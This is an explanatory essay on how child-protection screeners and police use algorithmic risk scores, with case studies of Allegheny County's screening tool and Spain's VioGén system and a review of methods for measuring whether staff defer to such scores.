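# How Social Workers and Police Use Algorithmic Risk Scores in Practice

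## Risk scores and the decisions they inform

An algorithmic risk score is a number or category, computed from data about a person, a family or a place, that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. Child protection agencies use such scores to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Police forces use them to decide where to send patrols, which victims need protection and which people to watch. The score usually goes to a practitioner, meaning a frontline worker who decides about individual cases, such as a call screener, social worker or police officer. Agencies generally leave the decision to that person.

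Observers disagree about how practitioners use risk scores. Some say staff treat the score as decisive, some say they weigh it as one input among many, and others say they follow it mainly when it agrees with what they already think. Agencies present human judgment as the safeguard against wrong scores, so that protection depends on how well staff actually exercise their judgment. If staff ignore the score altogether, the tool the agency paid for has no effect on their decisions.

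### Three kinds of tool

Some tools are statistical models built from administrative records. Analysts take several years of closed cases from an agency's databases, mark which ones ended badly, and fit a model that gives each piece of recorded information a weight. When a new case arrives, software looks up the same information and computes a score. Chicago's police used this approach in their Strategic Subject List, described in the think tank R Street's review of predictive policing, which gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for the likelihood of becoming a shooter or a victim. The city shut the list down in 2019.

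Other tools are questionnaires. The practitioner answers a fixed set of questions about the case, each answer carries points, and the total places the case in a band such as low, moderate or high. A form might add one point for an earlier investigation and two for a caregiver's drug use. Structured Decision Making is a set of such instruments common in American child welfare. In its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services compares it with the county's own automated model and notes that it depends on staff entering the answers by hand. VioGén, the Spanish police system for cases of partner violence, also starts from a form that officers complete. Practitioners who fill in a form can change the score by slanting an answer, whereas Allegheny's call screeners cannot alter the score the automated model produces.

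Police also use map forecasts, which assess places rather than people. PredPol, once the most widely used commercial product in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict property crime inside boxes roughly 500 feet across. In risk terrain modelling, analysts map features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, and can flag a location before anyone has reported a crime there. An officer with a map forecast decides whether to go to the location, how long to stay and what to do there, rather than how to handle a case.

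Police use stand-alone forecasting less than they once did, according to R Street, and vendors now include prediction in larger packages of police software. In child welfare, by contrast, the use of predictive models is growing. In May 2026 the US Administration for Children and Families offered agencies money to try these models, both to flag high-risk cases and to steer low-risk families away from the system (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). Ten jurisdictions won grants, though only a handful of agencies had adopted the technology by then, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*.

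### One referral in Allegheny County

The best-documented of these tools is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, home to Pittsburgh, introduced in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a case moves through it. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, which is a reason to treat their conclusions about its effects with caution but little reason to doubt their description of how it works. The county has revised the model several times, and the technical details below describe Version 2, which went live in late 2018.

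Suppose a teacher phones to say that two brothers, aged four and nine, keep arriving at school hungry and that their mother seems unwell. The call is a referral, which is a report to a child protection agency that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. State staff first classify it. Allegations that meet Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse must be investigated, whatever the risk score. The county decides whether to investigate the rest, which are mostly allegations of neglect and made up 85 percent of the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. The brothers' case is in this second group, so the county can either screen it in (send it for investigation) or screen it out (close it without one).

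The call screener takes down the teacher's account and looks up the family in the county's data warehouse, which links records from many public services. Screeners could already consult those records before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to weigh them, and managers could not confirm that anyone had looked. Now the screener enters the details of the call into the case system and clicks to run the tool.

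The software then draws on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records for everyone named in the referral. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists predictors such as how many referrals the child had in the past 90 days, how many months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The developers cut 451 candidate variables to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little. Race is not among the 126, although the county acknowledges that some of them correlate with it.

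The model uses these to estimate the chance that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county screens the referral in. Software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering five percent of child-referrals (one child in one referral). The score is therefore a rank, and a child with a 14 ranks above roughly two-thirds of the others. In the developers' test data, about 55 percent of the referrals that scored 20 led to removal within two years, so many children with the highest score stayed at home.

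Every child in the household gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest. If a four-year-old scores 14 and his brother scores 9, the screen shows 14 on a bar running from green to red. For very high or very low scores, the screen shows a label with a recommended response instead of the number. Some families get no score because the county has only basic facts about them, such as age and address. In April 2017, this was the case for about one referral in ten.

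The screener then recommends screening the referral in or out, and a supervisor decides after seeing the caller's account, the score and the recommendation. If the supervisor screens it in, an investigator from a regional office, who never sees the score, visits the home and talks to relatives and teachers. The investigator can close the matter, open a case for services or, in severe cases, seek a court order to remove the children. Screeners rarely learn the outcome. Between 2010 and 2019 the county screened in 44 percent of the referrals where it had a choice, and in about 5 percent of them a child left home within three months.

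### How a score can be wrong

A false positive is a case that the tool marks as dangerous but that turns out not to be. A false negative is a case that the tool does not mark as dangerous but that ends badly. Vaithianathan and colleagues published enough data to count both. Here, a referral is flagged if its highest score is 18 or more and it involves a child of 16 or under. At the rates in their table of test results, the tool flags 238 of every 1,000 referrals. A court removes a child within two years in about 113 of those, and the other 125 are false positives. About 98 of the 762 unflagged referrals also end in removal, so they are false negatives. The report's text gives a slightly lower figure for removals among flagged referrals than the table does. The test data came only from referrals that the county had investigated, so the proportions across all calls would differ.

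Lowering the cut-off would catch more of the 98 and add to the 125. Where to set it depends on how one weighs a needless investigation against a child left in danger, and that weighting cannot be derived from statistics.

People make the same two errors with or without a score. In the county's decisions, Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as a false negative if staff screened it out and a child entered foster care within six months, and as a false positive if staff screened it in and no child entered foster care in that time. They concede that false positives are hard to interpret. If an investigation gets a struggling family help and the children stay home as a result, the case still counts as a false positive.

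The usual summary of a model's accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to a randomly chosen child whom it did not. Random scoring would achieve 50 percent and a perfect ranking 100 percent. Version 2 reached 76 percent, so it put the children in the wrong order in roughly one pair out of four. It did slightly better for non-Black children (77 percent) than for Black children (74 percent). The developers reported 77 to 78 percent for the first version. They later found that they had split some siblings between the data for building the model and the data for testing it, which made the test too easy. The county now gives 70 percent for that version at its launch.

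An AUC measures how well a score ranks cases overall, but it does not show how many errors fall on either side of a given cut-off. It is also calculated as if the outcome in the data were the truth. Here that outcome is removal, which officials and judges decide and which is only a proxy for harm. Allegheny County says on its current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm". That wording is looser than what the model predicts.

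The developers knew of the problem and checked the scores against hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and the odds of a visit for an injury from abuse were 1.46 times as high. They also looked at cancer visits as a control, since a measure of abuse risk should not predict cancer. They found no clear link across all children, but among non-Black children, high-risk referrals were associated with more cancer visits. The hospital data support the claim that the score tracks danger to children, but the score may also track how often families come into contact with institutions of any kind.

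### Why staff have a choice, and what they know

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, gives the standard account of frontline discretion, the freedom that law and management leave workers to choose between responses. It covers police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public on the state's behalf. Lipsky argued that these workers need discretion because no rulebook can anticipate the situations they face and because their goals conflict, as when a social worker must protect a child but also keep the family together. Supervisors seldom see these encounters. Workers also lack the time and staff to meet demand, so they invent shortcuts, which become the policy that citizens experience.

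In late 2017, Allegheny County's screening office was short of staff and calls were rising. According to the county's Department of Human Services, screeners stopped following the full procedure and sorted referrals into piles by how serious the allegation sounded, before anyone had run the tool. A week or two later, some referrals from the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Nobody had ordered the change, and managers said they were lucky to notice it.

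Discretion also lets screeners use information that the score lacks. The model's inputs include the category of the current allegation, such as neglect or caregiver substance abuse, but not what the caller said. Only the screener knows whether the teacher saw bruises, whether a grandmother moved in last week, or whether the caller sounds like a parent in a custody fight. Custody fights distorted the first version of the tool, which also predicted repeat referrals and so gave high scores to children about whom feuding relatives kept phoning. That version left out the allegation because the developers reasoned that the screener could judge the call while the model scored the history. They added the category in Version 2 because screeners asked for it.

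The score is based on records that the screener could open but may not have time to read, or know how to weigh, in the 30 to 60 minutes that a typical referral takes. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of discussions among caseworkers elsewhere and found that, when they disagreed with a score, they faulted it for relying too heavily on history and missing context. This criticism fairly describes how such models work, but it does not show that the caseworkers were right in the cases where they disagreed.

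### What agencies tell staff, and two ways of using a score

Officially, practitioners make the decisions and use the score only as advice. Allegheny County says its tool is meant to "support, not replace, professional judgment", and its supervisors may decide against any score. Alex Adams, the federal official in charge of the 2026 grants, told StateScoop that the projects concern "decision support, not decision making". Oklahoma won one of the grants, and its child welfare director, Michael Williams, promised that data "will never replace" the experience and judgment of staff, as Tulsa Today reported in *OKDHS Secures $600K Federal Grant* (2026).

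Managers may still want staff decisions to match the scores more often than their assurances imply. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote that its tool does not dictate decisions, but in the same document it said it was considering a "stronger approach" to bring decisions on very high and very low scores into line with the model.

Official language of this kind permits reliance on a score but not deference to it. Reliance means letting the score affect the decision to any degree. For example, a screener who is inclined to close a referral might see a score of 16, return to the records, and find that a court removed an older sibling three years ago. The screener then weighs that removal alongside the caller's account and recommends an investigation. Deference means treating the score as settling the decision, regardless of other evidence. A screener who defers might see a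 16 on a similar referral and recommend an investigation without asking whether the caller's account supports one. The county's database would record both decisions in the same way, as a score of 16 and a referral that was screened in.

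## How to tell whether a score changed a decision

Records that pair scores with decisions make it easy to calculate an agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the score. They do not show the score's influence, which is how much seeing the score changes what staff decide in the same cases. Staff may match a score because they follow it, or because they would have made the same decision without it.

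### Agreement and influence

Suppose a tool marks each of 1,000 referrals "investigate" or "close". Practitioners would make the matching decision in 700 of them without seeing the mark, and they make it in 750 when they see it. Seeing the mark therefore produces a net shift of 50 decisions, or 5 percentage points. The agreement rate of 75 percent overstates the tool's influence because it includes matches that would have happened anyway.

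The net figure can also understate how many decisions the tool changed. A net shift of 50 decisions towards the score could mean that 50 moved towards it and none moved away. It could also mean that 90 moved towards it and 40 moved away, because some staff reacted against scores they thought absurd. In that case the tool changed 130 decisions.

Even a 95 percent agreement rate between staff and score does little to show whether the score changed decisions. If an agency's staff would match the score in 550 of 1,000 cases without seeing it, but match it in 950 after seeing it, they deferred to it in at least 400 of the 450 cases where they would have disagreed. That is near-total deference. If another agency's staff would match the score in 950 cases whether or not they saw it, the agreement rate is the same, but there is no evidence that the score influenced decisions. This could easily happen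 where most cases are clear-cut. Some agreement also arises by chance. If staff and the tool each close 90 percent of referrals independently, they will still match 82 percent of the time.

With a 20-point scale, an analyst must also choose the score at which a decision to investigate counts as agreeing with the tool. In Allegheny County, a 14 comes with no recommendation, so a screener can investigate or close the referral without contradicting the score. If the analyst moves the cut-off, the agreement rate changes even though the screeners' decisions stay the same.

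Laboratory researchers get around part of this problem by asking people for a decision before and after they see the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports both an agreement fraction and a switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which people changed their decision to match the advice. The switch fraction excludes cases of initial agreement because they don't clearly show whether people relied on the advice. In the 75 percent example, if nobody moved away from the score, the switch fraction is 50 out of 300, or about 17 percent.

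Unlike most experiments, an agency's files usually record only the final decision. For experiments that didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimated how often people accepted it by comparing them with a control group that received none. This method assumes that the two groups would have decided similarly without the advice. It also sets acceptance to zero when people moved away from the advice, so the estimate leaves out any backlash.

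### How far people move

When a judgement is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved as well as whether it moved. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a social worker puts the chance of serious harm to a child at 40 percent, the tool puts it at 80, and the social worker settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.25. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means the person adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the formula would divide by zero.

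People who receive advice usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32 percent of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37 percent towards neutral ones and 48 percent towards those who sounded expert. Psychologists tend to regard moving so little as a mistake, because averaging two independent estimates usually improves accuracy. That reasoning applies less well to a call screener, who may have read the same records that the model uses, so the two estimates may not be independent.

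Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that an average weight of 0.3 may come from someone who always moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times out of ten and adopts it entirely the other three. In their experiment, 89 people judged the mix of blue and orange in a display with a machine's help, and simple averaging described most of them best. A screener's final decision cannot be an average, because there is no halfway point between opening an investigation and closing the referral. Moving the screener's estimate from 40 to 50 percent might change the decision or leave it the same.

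### Relying on the score in the right cases

None of these measures shows whether following the score was wise. Researchers call the desirable pattern "appropriate reliance" and usually define it case by case, as accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance.

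Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that this definition judges people by what they could not have known. Suppose the score is right in 80 percent of the cases where it and the screener disagree, and nothing in the file shows which cases those are. Following the score every time is the screener's best policy, yet the usual definition counts over-reliance in the other 20 percent. Guo and colleagues instead define a reliance level as a probability:

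reliance level = Pr(the decision follows the score, given that the score and the person's own judgement differ)

The appropriate level of reliance is the one that an ideally rational person would reach with the same information. A person can rely on the score the right amount overall but follow it in the wrong cases, so the framework measures that failure separately from over-reliance and under-reliance.

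Suppose a screener and the score disagree on 100 referrals. In 50 of them the family has a long official record, and the score is right in 40. In the other 50 something has recently changed at home, and the screener is right in 40. Always following the score gets 50 decisions right, and so does always ignoring it. Following it only for the families with long records gets 80 right. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 50 percent, and relying on the score in the right cases produces 30 more correct decisions than always following or always ignoring it.

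Suppose two invented screeners, Dana and Luis, handle these referrals. Dana follows the score half the time, regardless of the kind of family, and on average gets 50 right. Dana relies on the score exactly as often as is ideal, but still loses the whole gain of 30. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss, the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Luis follows the score for all 50 families with long records and for 20 of the others, and on average gets 68 right. By following the score 70 percent of the time, Luis over-relies on it and loses 12 of the 30 possible extra correct decisions, a reliance loss of 40 percent. Luis has no discrimination loss, because 68 is the best average anyone could reach while following the score that often. A warning to trust the tool less might help Luis, but Dana needs to learn where the tool goes wrong.

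The distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted an earlier experiment, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants too trusting. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the advice more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Accepting the advice on the wrong questions reduced it far more. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the difference. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain in accuracy can come from following correct advice more often or from telling good advice from bad more reliably.

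When an agency closes a referral, it does not learn what an investigation would have found, so it has nothing like the answer key for an admission test. Using the framework also requires someone to decide how much weight to give each kind of error.

### What the research designs can show

To measure a score's influence in an agency, researchers need a way to estimate what staff would have decided without it. Override counts alone don't provide this. According to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, supervisors in the tool's early period overrode about a quarter of the screen-ins that the system labelled mandatory. Supervisors therefore didn't always defer to the tool, but the count doesn't show what they would have done with the other three-quarters without it. According to the same summary, staff screened out one in four of the highest-risk referrals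 before the tool existed. If the two figures covered the same kind of referral, the mandatory label would seem to have had no effect. But they may not, and the county also reports that screen-ins of high-scoring referrals rose after the launch.

A before-and-after comparison has a baseline, but it can't separate the score's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. According to the county's summary, an evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the rate of case openings fell 20 percent among referrals within the tool's scope. Openings fell by a similar proportion among the abuse reports that the county must investigate regardless of the score, so a change in policy or circumstances could explain both declines.

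Researchers can avoid this problem by randomising which cases have a visible score. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of this kind in Colorado, where screening teams could see scores for some households and not for others. The two groups of families were alike on average, so a difference in their treatment can be attributed to access to the score. This effect differs somewhat from the effect of reading the score, because consulting it was voluntary and the teams' notes record a score in only about 73 percent of the cases where one was available. The same workers also handled both groups. If they learned something from the scored cases and applied it to the others, the trial would understate the score's influence.

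Trials can also show at which risk levels the score affects decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* found that access to the score in Northampton County increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial that compared a judge alone, the judge with a risk score, and the score alone. But a trial measures differences between groups, so it cannot identify the particular families for whom the score changed the decision.

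An accident can sometimes partly substitute for a trial. In the county studied in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan 2026), software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent. The two sessions received different mixes of callers and allegations, so this 11-point gap does not measure the score's influence. The standard remedy, difference-in-differences, subtracts the gap that existed before the launch, assuming it would otherwise have stayed the same. Haim and Vaithianathan lacked precise morning and afternoon labels for the earlier period and relied on statistical controls, which makes their design weaker than a trial. Comparing cases where teams opened the score with cases where they did not would be even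 weaker, because the person leading the meeting chose when to look.

A software fault that displays wrong scores allows a narrower test of whether screeners follow the score even when it is wrong. Normally a high score and a worrying file go together, so nobody can tell which one the screener responded to. When the score is wrong, the two may no longer match. When this happened in Allegheny County, decisions followed the correct scores, which staff had not seen, more closely than the faulty ones on their screens. This is evidence against blind deference, though the displayed score may still have had some effect. Small errors are a poor test, because a screener would probably treat a 14 and a 15 alike.

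Researchers can also compare cases just above and just below a threshold. In Allegheny County, if a family with a child under 16 scores 17, staff see the number. If the family scores 18, they see a high-risk label and the decision is preset to investigate. Referrals just either side of that threshold have almost the same estimated risk, so a sudden jump in investigations there probably comes from the label and the preset. The comparison requires the model's underlying probabilities, because each whole score covers a wide band of cases. It doesn't show how staff treat scores far from the threshold, such as a 6. It also fails if staff can push cases over the threshold, as they can with a questionnaire.

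Vignette experiments give researchers the most control. Participants read an invented case, and researchers vary the score at random while keeping the facts fixed, or vary the family's ethnicity while keeping the score fixed. This is the most direct way to test for selective adherence, in which people follow a score when it fits their prior judgement and discount it when it does not. Participants can also give a first judgement before they see the score, though this might make them think harder than they would at work. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment on predicting re-arrest that tested this ordering and found no clear difference in accuracy. The larger weakness is that no child is at risk, no supervisor will review the decision, and the participants are often members of the public.

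Interviews reveal things that a dataset leaves out. Some Allegheny screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, which a count of overrides would not have shown. But people do not always know what influenced them, and Love and colleagues cite experiments in which people's stated trust in a machine poorly predicted whether they used its advice.

Researchers can observe decisions directly instead of relying on workers' memories. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams discussed a referral and reached a view before they opened the score, so researchers could use recordings to check whether teams changed their minds after seeing it. Wildeman and his colleagues had transcripts covering 207 referrals, some of which had scores, and found two decisions that changed after the team saw a high score. The workers knew that researchers were recording them. They also liked to guess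 the score in advance, so the number they expected may have influenced the discussion before they saw the real one.

### When the score changes the discussion

Checking only whether decisions moved towards the score will miss other kinds of influence. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills found that teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, and that access to the score barely changed this. An analyst who looked only at whether decisions agreed with the score would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

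The teams' notes suggest otherwise. When teams could see the score, they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing or history, such as "new" or "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past and let them focus more on how the current report fitted into it. A worker might see a 17, ask what had changed since the last investigation, learn that a violent partner had moved out, and close the referral. The records would show that decision as an override, even though the score had influenced it.

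The evidence for this account is suggestive. Grimon and Mills chose the word lists themselves, the notes varied in quality, and the result for siblings and custody narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also could not rule out that seeing any number, whatever its value, would have prompted the same questions.

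## The view that the score decides

Some critics think human review of risk scores is mostly a formality. They argue that agencies leave the decision to a practitioner but give that person little time to question the score and good reasons not to.

### Eubanks on Allegheny, Green on oversight rules

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made this argument about Allegheny County in *Automating Inequality* (2018), after sitting with call screeners in the tool's first months. She accepted that the county had designed the tool to support screeners rather than replace them. But she reported that screeners had asked for permission to change their risk ratings after seeing the score. A manager also told her that when a screener's research doesn't match the score, the screener has usually missed something. Eubanks concluded that screeners were learning to match their judgments to the model's scores.

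She also said that discretion had moved from the screeners to people families never meet, who choose the outcome the model predicts and the variables it uses. She thought this was a loss even if screeners are sometimes biased. She argued that most of the racial disparity in Allegheny arises when people decide whom to report, and that a screener who is free to close a weak referral can correct some of it.

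Her evidence consists of conversations and a short period of observation. It shows what one manager expected and some screeners wanted, but it doesn't include a count of decisions. The county's own figures include overrides of mandatory screen-ins, which fit poorly with a literal reading of her claim.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a more general case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's output. These policies assume that people can recognise a wrong output. Green reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly can't, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice, and that requiring oversight therefore adds little protection. He thinks it also does harm, because human oversight makes a doubtful tool look acceptable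 and shifts the blame for its failures from the agency and the vendor to the frontline worker. He would require agencies to show in advance, with evidence open to public review, that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

Green thinks oversight can fail even where staff often override the score, if they override it in the wrong cases, so he doesn't claim that they always obey it. Counting overrides therefore can't refute him, though it gives direct evidence about the simpler claim that staff defer to the score.

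### Why people stop checking

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong instructions even when reliable instruments in front of them showed something else. A police officer who stops asking questions once a system rates a victim as low risk makes the first kind of error.

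Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people monitor automation least well when they are handling several tasks at once. Both experts and novices showed automation bias, and training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. Most of the studies came from settings such as aviation, where an instrument can immediately show that the computer is wrong. An officer assessing a violent partner has no such instrument, so checking the score takes longer and reveals less.

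The risk of blame gives staff another reason to go along with the score. Suppose a call screener closes a referral that scored 19, and a month later a parent badly injures the child. The file will show the 19 and the name of the person who closed the referral. If the screener had instead opened a needless investigation, the family would have suffered, but probably nobody would have asked the screener to explain. An officer who accepted a low score can also deflect blame by pointing to the system's rating. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a worker who takes the blame for a system that he or she barely controls.

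A score that comes without reasons is also hard to dispute. A screener who learns something reassuring about a family can't tell whether the score already reflects it. When the software pre-fills an answer, accepting it takes no effort, but changing it may mean writing a justification or asking a supervisor.

### How VioGén produces a risk level

VioGén, the Spanish police system for partner violence, combines these conditions on a national scale. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007, and police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. Police had carried out more than eight million assessments by January 2026 (El País, *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026).

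When police learn that a man may have attacked or threatened his partner or former partner, an officer interviews the woman and fills in a form, which is always completed by the officer. The officer should also try to check her account against witnesses, relatives and documents. The 2019 version of the form has 35 indicators, including whether the man used a weapon, whether threats have escalated in the past six months, and whether the woman has told him she wants to leave. Software adds up the weights of the indicators the officer marks as present and converts the total into a risk level.

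The ministry has kept the current formula secret. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system, declined to disclose it for AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). But his earlier work describes a previous version in detail, and Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, drew on it for *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The developers followed 3,907 women who had reported violence in late 2015 and gave each indicator a weight based on how strongly it predicted another attack. They doubled most of the weights for 13 indicators that experts linked to homicide. Totals up to 9.4 meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and up to the maximum of 77 extreme.

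The developers set these thresholds to keep false negatives low, to place most grave cases above medium, and to match the number of women at each level to the resources available to protect them. Because of the third aim, a risk level is partly a decision about rationing, and an officer who defers to the level also accepts that decision. Eticas goes further and concludes that the system assigns only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle, which is too strong given the other two aims.

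Each level has its own set of police measures. The lowest levels involve mainly follow-up calls, while higher ones involve patrols near the woman's home and checks on the man's movements, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock.

The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), a protocol that took effect on 30 June 2025. It makes the measures for each level compulsory and abolishes the negligible level, partly because some women with that rating had gone on to suffer serious attacks. Police must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within 30 days. For a low-risk case they have 60 days if court measures are in force and 90 if not. Unless something new comes to light,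 a mistaken low rating therefore leaves a woman with less protection and delays the next chance to correct it.

### Officers can raise the level but not lower it

Once the software has assigned a level, an officer may raise it but not lower it. Under the 2025 protocol, an officer who raises the level at a first assessment should base the change on signs that the form's indicators do not reflect. Suppose the form records that a man threatened his partner with a knife, and the total still comes out low. An officer who thinks the formula gives the threat too little weight has no clear ground for raising the level. Yet the same protocol describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the system.

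Officers seldom use their power to change the risk level that VioGén assigns. According to the figure critics cite most, they leave it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both took that figure from a 2014 study, which predates the current form and protocol. Officials also gave The New York Times a figure of about 95 percent in 2024, but it isn't clear whether they had recounted or were repeating the old result. Eticas treats the figure as proof that VioGén is, in practice, an automated system with minimal human oversight.

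Working conditions make it plausible that officers defer to the score. A commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrived there every day, and a police union said that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims. Eticas reports that only 2,000 of the 27,000 officers who monitor VioGén cases specialise in gender violence. Raising the risk level also creates work that leaving it unchanged does not, because the compulsory measures for the higher level apply at once and the officer's own unit may have to provide them.

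### Women killed after a low rating

On the night of 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack and that he regularly punched and kicked her. An officer worked through VioGén's 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as low. The police accepted the rating and she went home without further protection. Her husband left custody the next day and killed her seven weeks later. The New York Times found that police had not interviewed her neighbours or the staff of her children's school, who said they had seen signs of trouble. Hemid's brother-in-law had asked her public lawyer for help. He said the lawyer told him the police would do nothing because the risk score was low.

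In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband punched and choked her. They interviewed her for about five hours, so lack of time can't explain why her risk was rated negligible. The next day a judge, who had separate legal powers, relied on the same rating and on her husband's lack of a criminal record in refusing her a restraining order. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her.

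Of the 990 women whose current or former partners killed them between 2007 and 2024, police had assessed 247 with VioGén. The ministry would not release those women's ratings. The New York Times instead used a judicial agency's reports on 98 of the killings, and found that 55 of the women, or 56 percent, had negligible or low ratings. Of 126 women whose partners killed them after a police report, Eticas found that 56 percent had no protection order. Judges grant those orders, so the Eticas figure reflects court decisions as well as scores and doesn't confirm the newspaper's.

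The 55 deaths need to be compared with the number of women who had low ratings. In 2024, about 83 percent of active cases were at the two lowest levels. If that share had held throughout, women rated medium or above would have made up 17 percent of cases but 44 percent of the deaths, and they would have been killed at nearly four times the rate of the other women. The real gap was probably wider, because in most earlier years an even larger share of women had the lowest ratings. The ratings do separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, even though more than half of the deaths in the judicial reports were among women rated at the two lowest levels.

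Similar cases have continued under the new protocol. In January 2026, in Alhaurín el Grande, Málaga province, a man killed a 33-year-old woman whom police had rated as low risk (La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén*, 2026). In October the Madrid regional government said that partners or former partners had killed eight women in the region in 2025. Four of the women were in VioGén, all with low ratings (Infobae's *La mitad de las víctimas de violencia de género en Madrid*, 2026). The regional minister Miguel Ángel García Martín said the algorithms don't work. But only 132 of Madrid's 12,851 active cases were rated high or extreme risk, so some victims will come from the lower levels even if the ratings are good.

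These deaths show that ratings were wrong, or that the danger grew after the assessment. They are evidence of deference to the score only where the officer had a reason to raise the risk level, or could easily have found one. Hemid's case comes closest to meeting this condition, because nobody spoke to the neighbours who had heard her scream.

### The ministry's position and the next protocol

The ministry maintains that professionals make the decisions. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas*, Fernando Miró, who directs the university research centre that is revising the system, called this the ministry's "red line". He said an algorithm can't decide by itself and that VioGén is an expert system in which professionals decide. According to the 2025 protocol, the system doesn't use machine learning and its thresholds don't change as it runs.

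Officials also defend the results, telling The New York Times that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 percent of cases to 15 percent since 2007. This comparison doesn't isolate VioGén's effect, because Spain changed much else in its response to partner violence over those years. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied VioGén, told the newspaper that its effectiveness remains unclear. The ministry objected to judging the system by the ratings of women who were later killed, because some died more than a year after their first assessment and others were killed by a different partner.

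The ministry also argues that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, and its own figures support this. Since 2019 VioGén has run a second calculation to identify cases that could end in homicide. In the developers' study, it flagged 84 percent of the cases that ended in a killing and wrongly flagged 40 percent of the others. About 0.03 percent of the women who report violence are later killed. If the study's rates held for 100,000 such women, the calculation would flag about 25 of the 30 who would later be killed and about 40,000 others. An officer who tries to correct the software faces the same difficulty, since nearly every woman whose case looks alarming will survive. This supports Green's doubt that a human reviewer can catch the errors that matter most.

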